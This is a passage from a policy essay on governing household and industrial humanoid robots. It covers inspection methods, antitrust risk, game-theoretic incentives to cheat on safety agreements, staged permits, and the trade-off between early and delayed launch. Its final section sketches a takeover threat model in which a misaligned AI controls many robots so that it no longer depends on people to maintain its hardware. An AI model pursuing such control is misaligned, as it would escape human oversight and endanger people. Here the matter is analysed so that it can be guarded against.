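| Where they work | Visit customers and check location records | Sell through a reseller | Months |
| Software version | Compare a log of approved versions with robots picked at random | Hide a remote switch in an approved version | Months to years |
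| Degree of autonomy | Compare operators' hours with robots' working hours | Log operators who aren't watching | Possibly years |

An inspector could check how autonomous a company's robots are by comparing the hours they work with the operator hours the company pays for. If 1,000 robots work eight hours a day and each robot has its own full-time operator, the company needs 8,000 operator-hours a day. If it pays for only 800, either the robots did 90% of the work by themselves or each operator was watching ten of them. The inspector would still have to find out which, but the comparison would narrow the search.

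Chip suppliers could help inspectors check a robot's software. A chip in the robot's main computer can sign a record of which program is running, and an inspector could compare this with the approved version. MERICS finds that Chinese humanoid makers rely heavily on Nvidia technology, according to ChinaTechNews, so Nvidia alone could put this feature into a large share of the world's humanoids. The signature identifies the program but doesn't show whether it is safe. And if Chinese makers saw the feature as an American monitoring device, they would have another reason to switch to Chinese chips.

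Makers won't show their source code to rivals, and they shouldn't have to. An independent laboratory could examine the code and tell the other parties only whether the maker had kept its promise.

### Antitrust law

American courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal, whatever the competitors' reasons. They judge many other agreements by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. Gan notes that US Department of Justice guidance applies this approach to qualifying joint research and standards work. Gan also cites a law firm's warning that the regular meetings planned under the Accord may still raise antitrust concerns. An agreement that no company will sell more than 100 home robots would be much riskier, because it looks like a limit on output.

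Officials have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. Robot makers that meet to decide how much safety is enough could also agree to do only the minimum.

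Companies face less antitrust risk when each makes its promise to a regulator. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the federal government was planning. The Justice Department investigated whether the four had broken antitrust law, then dropped the case in early 2020 without charging anyone. Such an investigation could still deter a startup with no antitrust lawyers from making a similar promise.

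The current administration may be more relaxed about antitrust. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But he was talking about whether a few companies dominate the market, not about safety agreements. Private parties can also sue for three times their losses, regardless of the administration's position. Congress could remove the legal doubt by exempting safety agreements that a public agency approves and supervises.

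### Outsiders who gain when others wait

Competitors that never joined an agreement can also weaken it. Suppose an outsider takes enough sales from the two makers in the model to reduce *R* from 3 to 2, while *T* and *P* stay the same. The right-hand side of the condition rises from 0.5 to 0.75. To keep the agreement, a maker then needs a δ of at least 0.75 if cheating is detected after one quarter, and at least 0.91 if it is detected after three. If the outsider reduces *R* by another 1, *R* equals *P*, and even the most patient maker has no reason to comply.

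How much companies outside an agreement matter depends on the market. Five Chinese companies shipped about 85% of the world's humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, so an agreement among them would cover most humanoids now being shipped. It would do little for American homes, where 1X and Figure are the main companies to watch. An agreement among American makers would currently face fewer outside competitors, because the United States has blocked most new foreign models.

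The parties could make their agreement take effect only after companies with, say, 80% of the market have signed. This protects those that sign early, but it lets a large company block the agreement by staying out. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several haven't.

### Testing an agreement on home robots

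A staged agreement for household humanoids might set these limits for each maker:

| Stage | Homes | Supervision | Hours without a serious injury before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A person watches constantly and can stop the robot | 60,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | A remote operator is on call | 1.5 million |
| 3 | No limit | None required | Injury reports continue |

If each home has one robot that works four hours a day, the first stage takes about five months and the second about six. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, passing the first stage rules out a rate above one serious injury per 20,000 hours, and passing the second rules out a rate above one per 500,000 hours.

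The second stage would fail most robots that seriously injure people half as often as the limit allows. Such a robot, averaging one serious injury per million hours, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 1.5 million hours without one. A better rule would allow a small number of injuries but require more hours, and would treat design faults differently from freak accidents.

A requirement of zero injuries also gives makers a reason to hide the first one, as Cruise did when it left out of its report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The penalty for concealing an injury should therefore be much worse than the consequences of reporting it.

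The next table applies the repeated-game condition to two makers, one with plenty of cash (δ = 0.95 per quarter) and one that may soon run out (δ = 0.7). It assumes that the other makers discover extra robots after one quarter and a secret cut in supervision after three quarters.

| Temptation | Rich maker | Startup |
|---|---|---|
| Put robots in too many homes | Keeps the agreement | Keeps the agreement |
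| Cut supervision with a software update | Keeps the agreement | Cheats |
| Too many homes, with an outsider taking sales | Keeps the agreement | Cheats |
| Cut supervision, with an outsider taking sales | Keeps the agreement | Cheats |

A deposit that cheaters lose could keep the startup honest. To deter a secret cut in supervision when no outsider is taking sales, the deposit would have to be about 6.1, or two quarters' profit under the agreement. A company with four months of money left can't lock that much away, but an insurer could guarantee the deposit for a fee and would then want to inspect the robots itself. Faster detection would be cheaper than a deposit. If inspectors compared operators' hours with robots' hours every month, they could discover the missing supervision within a quarter, and the startup would keep its word without a deposit unless an outsider was taking sales.

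The limits on the number of homes are also the part of the agreement most likely to break antitrust law if the makers set them privately. A state government could avoid both problems by writing the same stages into a permit, as California does for driverless cars. The permit would bind makers outside the agreement that want to sell in that state, and no company would have to trust its rivals to comply.

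Makers can share injury reports and working hours through an independent body before a permit system exists. Sharing accident records doesn't limit anyone's sales, so it carries much less legal risk than an agreement that does, especially if the body removes commercial details. It would also give a regulator the accident rates it needs to decide how many hours each permit stage should require.

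## When slower deployment is safer, and when delay does harm

A permit that requires thousands of supervised hours also keeps the robot from most of the people who want it. If the robot would have been safer than the people doing the job, the delay will lead to some injuries that it would have prevented. Whether waiting helps depends on how safe the robot is compared with people at launch, and on how much faster it improves once customers are using it.

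### An invented example

Suppose people cause 100 injuries a year at some task, and robots doing all of it would cause 120 in their first year. Testing alone cuts the robots' rate by 10% a year, while deployment cuts it by 30% because customers expose faults that a test site doesn't. The maker can launch now or wait two years, by which time testing will have cut the robots' rate to 97, below people's 100. The table also shows what happens if deployment cuts the rate by only 12% a year. All the numbers are invented, and the yearly figures are rounded.

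| Injuries in year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, 30% | 120 | 84 | 59 | 41 | 29 | 333 |
| Wait two years, 30% | 100 | 100 | 97 | 68 | 48 | 413 |
| Launch now, 12% | 120 | 106 | 93 | 82 | 72 | 472 |
| Wait two years, 12% | 100 | 100 | 97 | 86 | 75 | 458 |

The two policies break even when deployment cuts the injury rate by about 14% a year. To justify an early launch on safety grounds, a maker therefore has to show that its robots learn noticeably faster from customer use than from tests. Outsiders can't check such a claim without published injury rates.

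The answer also depends on how long one keeps counting. Over 12 years instead of five, launching now wins narrowly even at 12%.

The result depends even more on how dangerous the job is when people do it. If people cause one injury a year at the task, a rate closer to that of folding laundry than of driving, launching now leads to 333 injuries in the 30% case, waiting leads to 215, and leaving the job to people leads to five. The argument for a household robot then has to depend on other benefits, such as free time or help for someone who can't do the chores.

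A small trial can beat both launching now and waiting. Suppose robots do 5% of the work for the first two years and improve at a rate halfway between their rates in testing and in full deployment. In the 12% case the five-year total is 454, slightly better than under either policy. In the 30% case it is 369, which is worse than launching now but much better than waiting.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, makes a similar distinction between learning from pilots and learning from full deployment. It adds that lessons tied to one design lose much of their value when the company replaces that design. Humanoid makers release new models every year or two, so some of what they learn from an early launch will soon become outdated.

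### RAND's case against waiting

The best-known argument against delay concerns driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study for the research organization RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing the cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce deaths in the long run under any of the conditions they tried, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

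RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach the same share of driving after 30 years, saving 580,000.

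These figures depend on what Kalra and Groves (2017) put into the model. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, they explain that users supply assumptions about how quickly people will adopt the cars and how quickly the cars will improve. The model calculates the resulting deaths rather than predicting those rates. In both scenarios, the cars are also safer than human drivers from their first day on sale, so the comparison doesn't support launching a machine that is still more dangerous than the people it replaces.

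In this pair of scenarios, waiting delays nearly perfect cars by only five years, from 2035 to 2040. Most of the lost lives must therefore result from the 20-year delay in starting to replace dangerous human driving.

Kalra and Groves thought that waiting could match an early launch only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which they found implausible. Waymo has since come close to improving that way, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and fewer than 5,000 cars. Its 270 million driverless miles are less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. But Waymo needed public roads and paying passengers, so its record is better evidence for small deployments than for testing only on closed tracks.

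### What the death toll leaves out

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), safety engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen criticize the RAND study's approach. One objection is that nobody can tell at launch whether a car is 10% safer. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 74 million miles. A company would have to drive about 20 billion miles, over 70 times as far as Waymo had gone by June 2026, to have even a 50% chance of showing a 10% lower death rate with 95% confidence. Injuries are more common, so a company could detect a difference in them sooner, but every software update partly resets the count.

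A driverless car can also achieve a 10% improvement in safety even if its computer drives worse than a person would. Koopman and Widen imagine a driverless car whose whole advantage comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same car would be safer still. A care robot should likewise be compared with a nurse who has a good mechanical hoist, not one who has to lift patients alone.

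The ethical objection to an early launch is that it can endanger some people now to make others safer later. In the 30% case of the invented example, early launch causes four extra injuries in the first two years and prevents 84 in the next three. Most people would probably accept that if everyone ran the same risk, but it is harder to defend if the people hurt first are customers' children and the people who benefit later are factory owners.

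In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman asks readers to imagine that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doubts that the public would accept this, and he is surely right. He would set several minimum requirements, including no more overall harm than human drivers cause and no substantial extra risk for any identifiable group. He thinks a car that fails any of them isn't ready, however well it does on the rest. Once a car meets them all, he sees no reason to wait for perfection.

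Kalra's own position isn't far from this. She told RAND that the right moment probably lies somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry. That fear looks exaggerated for the United States, where Uber's fatal crash in 2018 hardly slowed its competitors. (Kalra's husband was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles at the time of the study. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on it.)

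### When regulation helps in a race, and when it hurts

Competing makers may not choose even the speed that is best for themselves. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between pairs of developers that either take precautions or skip them. Skipping precautions makes a developer *s* times as fast but carries a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its winnings. Over time, developers copy whoever earns more. The experiment with 338 players used very similar rules.

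Suppose first that the prize is near, so that it matters far more than the income earned along the way. Two careful developers share the prize *B* after *W* rounds, an average of *B*/(2*W*) each per round. Two reckless ones finish *s* times as fast and average (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*). The careful pair does better when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But a reckless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Against an equal mix of careful and reckless opponents, recklessness earns 3*s*(1 − *p*) times as much as care. Developers therefore settle on care only when

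*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers skip precautions even though they would all earn more by taking them, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they take precautions even without regulation. Below 33%, a rule that slows them down reduces welfare in the model, because the time saved outweighs the occasional setback. Adding competitors raises the upper limit, so regulation helps over a wider range.

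Ordinary income matters more when the prize is distant. In one of the paper's examples, a developer's share of that income is 2 per round and precautions cost 1. Without monitoring, two reckless developers do better than two careful ones whenever *p* is below 50%. But developers choose care in part of that range, where Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking and monitor less.

This advice doesn't carry over well to robots, because "welfare" in the model means the developers' average earnings. A setback can hurt the developer or, in one extension, its competitors, but never bystanders. If each setback also causes the public a loss *h* times the developer's, the first limit becomes (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*). With *s* = 1.5 and *h* = 1, it falls from 33% to 17%. With *h* = 9, which is possible for a startup with little to lose, it falls to about 3%.

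A company whose investors will pay only for the first successful household robot is close to the near-prize case. A company that rents out dancing robots is closer to the distant-prize case because it earns money as it goes, but its robots perform in front of crowds, where the model's argument for less monitoring is weakest.

### Rewards or penalties

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds two ways for careful developers to influence others in the race where the prize is near. A careful developer can slow a reckless rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up another careful developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Doing either also slows its own progress somewhat.

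In the middle band, where regulation helps, penalties usually reduce recklessness more than rewards do. They can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. Rewards do better only if the giver gives up a lot and the recipient gains much more than the giver loses.

Below that band, very effective penalties suppress risk-taking that would have raised the developers' earnings, while rewards do not. The paper therefore recommends rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft.

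The risk from household humanoids is unknown, which seems to favor rewards, although the risk may turn out to be large and the model again leaves out the victims. A government could use both rewards and fines, offering faster permit decisions to companies that share their injury records and fining those that hide them.

### Harm that can't be undone

Waiting is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive said that physical AI has no refresh button: "You have to deal with the consequences of it." He had a commercial interest, since he was criticizing competitors that rely on a single AI system, but the point applies to any robot that can injure someone.

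Suppose a robot would benefit its users by $10 million a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, which one more year of testing would reveal. Waiting gives up $9 million of expected benefits. Launching now has an expected cost of a tenth of the damage the flaw would cause, so waiting is better if that damage exceeds $90 million.

The harm from deploying too early depends heavily on how quickly the maker can stop it, so a good way of withdrawing robots partly substitutes for delay. A company with 100 supervised robots can recall them all the same afternoon, so it has little reason to wait, but a company that has published its software for anyone to install can't recall the copies.

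Robots get harder to withdraw as people come to depend on them. California could bar Waymo from freeways with little harm to the public because passengers had other ways to travel. But a regulator that finds a dangerous fault in a care home's lifting robots may have to leave them running if the home has dismissed its night staff.

Liu relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book. A new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects, and by the time they are clear, it is hard to change. Some effects appear only in use, so waiting alone doesn't solve this. A small deployment can reveal those effects while people can still do without the robots. For example, the care home could keep its night staff for the first year. This would cost money, but the home would still be able to switch the robots off.

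### Three governance lags

Delay can also give governments time to catch up. In April 2026 Liu divided governance lag into three parts.

| Lag | What comes late | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Reliable information about where robots work and what they do | How often companies report, how old the data are and what share of robots they cover |
| Institutional | Action by a regulator or another public body | Time from a verified warning sign to a formal review, a new obligation or funded help |
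| Distributive | Support for workers and regions that lose out | Time from a measurable fall in wages, hours or jobs to the arrival of support |

Evidence about the safety of driverless cars lags behind their deployment, even though companies must report many of their crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, but its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the current system for collecting data couldn't keep track of a large expansion. There is no such system for humanoid robots.

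How long institutions take to respond depends on which event one counts from. California barred Waymo from freeways six days after the construction-closure incidents of November 2026, but about five months after Waymo recalled cars for a similar fault. China's mandatory standards for humanoid robots will probably take effect more than two years after their proposal.

Liu is mainly concerned with jobs, where the distributive lag matters. Robots can take over tasks long before they eliminate an occupation. If robots start moving goods around a warehouse, the pickers and packers still have jobs, so employment statistics would show nothing unusual, but they may lose hours or have to work at the robots' pace.

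To catch such changes, Liu wants large users and suppliers to report each system's software version, location, tasks and operating hours, along with changes in employees' hours. In one example, a review begins if robots' hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. A review could lead to advance notice for workers or retraining that the company helps pay for. Funds set up beforehand would support workers automatically, so they wouldn't have to wait for a new law.

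Liu admits that these thresholds are untested and that companies could manipulate the figures. The reporting would still give safety regulators data on operating hours, which they now lack.

Slow institutions are a good reason to delay deployment only if they use the extra time. Keeping robots out of homes for two more years would achieve very little if makers still didn't have to report injuries afterward. But the harm from a late response rises quickly as deployment grows. If the number of robots doubles every year, a rule that takes three years to write will be finished when there are eight times as many robots as when work on it began.

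### Many robots under one AI

Some people worry about much greater harm than household accidents. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might control a large share of the world's robots. People could also misuse an AI that works as intended. For example, a government with enough obedient robots could put down protests without needing soldiers who might refuse.

Robots would matter to a misaligned AI partly because the machines it runs on need upkeep. People now run the power stations, repair the data centers and make the chips, so an AI that turned against people would soon lose its electricity and working hardware. If robots did all that work, the AI could manage without people.

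A whole fleet can also fail without any hostile intent. Koopman and Widen warn of faulty updates, and of power cuts and overloaded phone networks that affect hundreds of cars at once. If a million robots each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of seriously injuring someone, they would cause about 1,000 injuries a year, or three a day. If there were instead a 0.1% chance per year of an update that made every robot injure someone, the average would still be 1,000 a year, but a million injuries would happen at once, and no hospital system could cope.

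A good safety record would be very weak evidence about the second danger. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, ten years without such an update would rule out only a yearly chance above 30%. Makers can reduce the danger by sending each update to a few robots first and giving robots a stop control that doesn't depend on the network. Regulators could also limit how many robots in one city run the same software.

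The number of robots could grow very fast if robots built more robots. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, researchers at the think tank Forethought, argued in 2025 that once AI can do all the necessary thinking, fully automated factories might be able to double themselves about once a year. At that rate, 100,000 humanoids would become a billion in a little over 13 years. Getting started could be slow, because today's humanoids can't run a factory, let alone build one. Mines, power supplies and parts such as precision gears could also slow growth.

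Critics reply that robots are still too few to matter on this scale. The 2024 figures Liu gives imply about 546,000 new industrial robots worldwide, roughly ten times Counterpoint's forecast for humanoid shipments in 2026. Most of those industrial robots are conventional machines built for narrow tasks. Liu accepts that robots running on general models are still mostly in research, pilots or early commercial use.

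A second reply is that a dangerous AI would do its damage by digital means first. It could break into computers, steal money or pay people to act for it, all without a robot. This is convincing for the next few years, so keeping a few hundred humanoids out of homes would do almost nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe. It is less reassuring about the longer term, because an AI that had gained power through computers would still need people or machines to maintain them.

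The two replies support different rules for small and large fleets. A trial in 100 homes needs protection against falls and collisions. A company that wants to run a million robots on one model should also have to show, before it reaches that scale, that neither a bad update nor an intruder could make them all dangerous at once.
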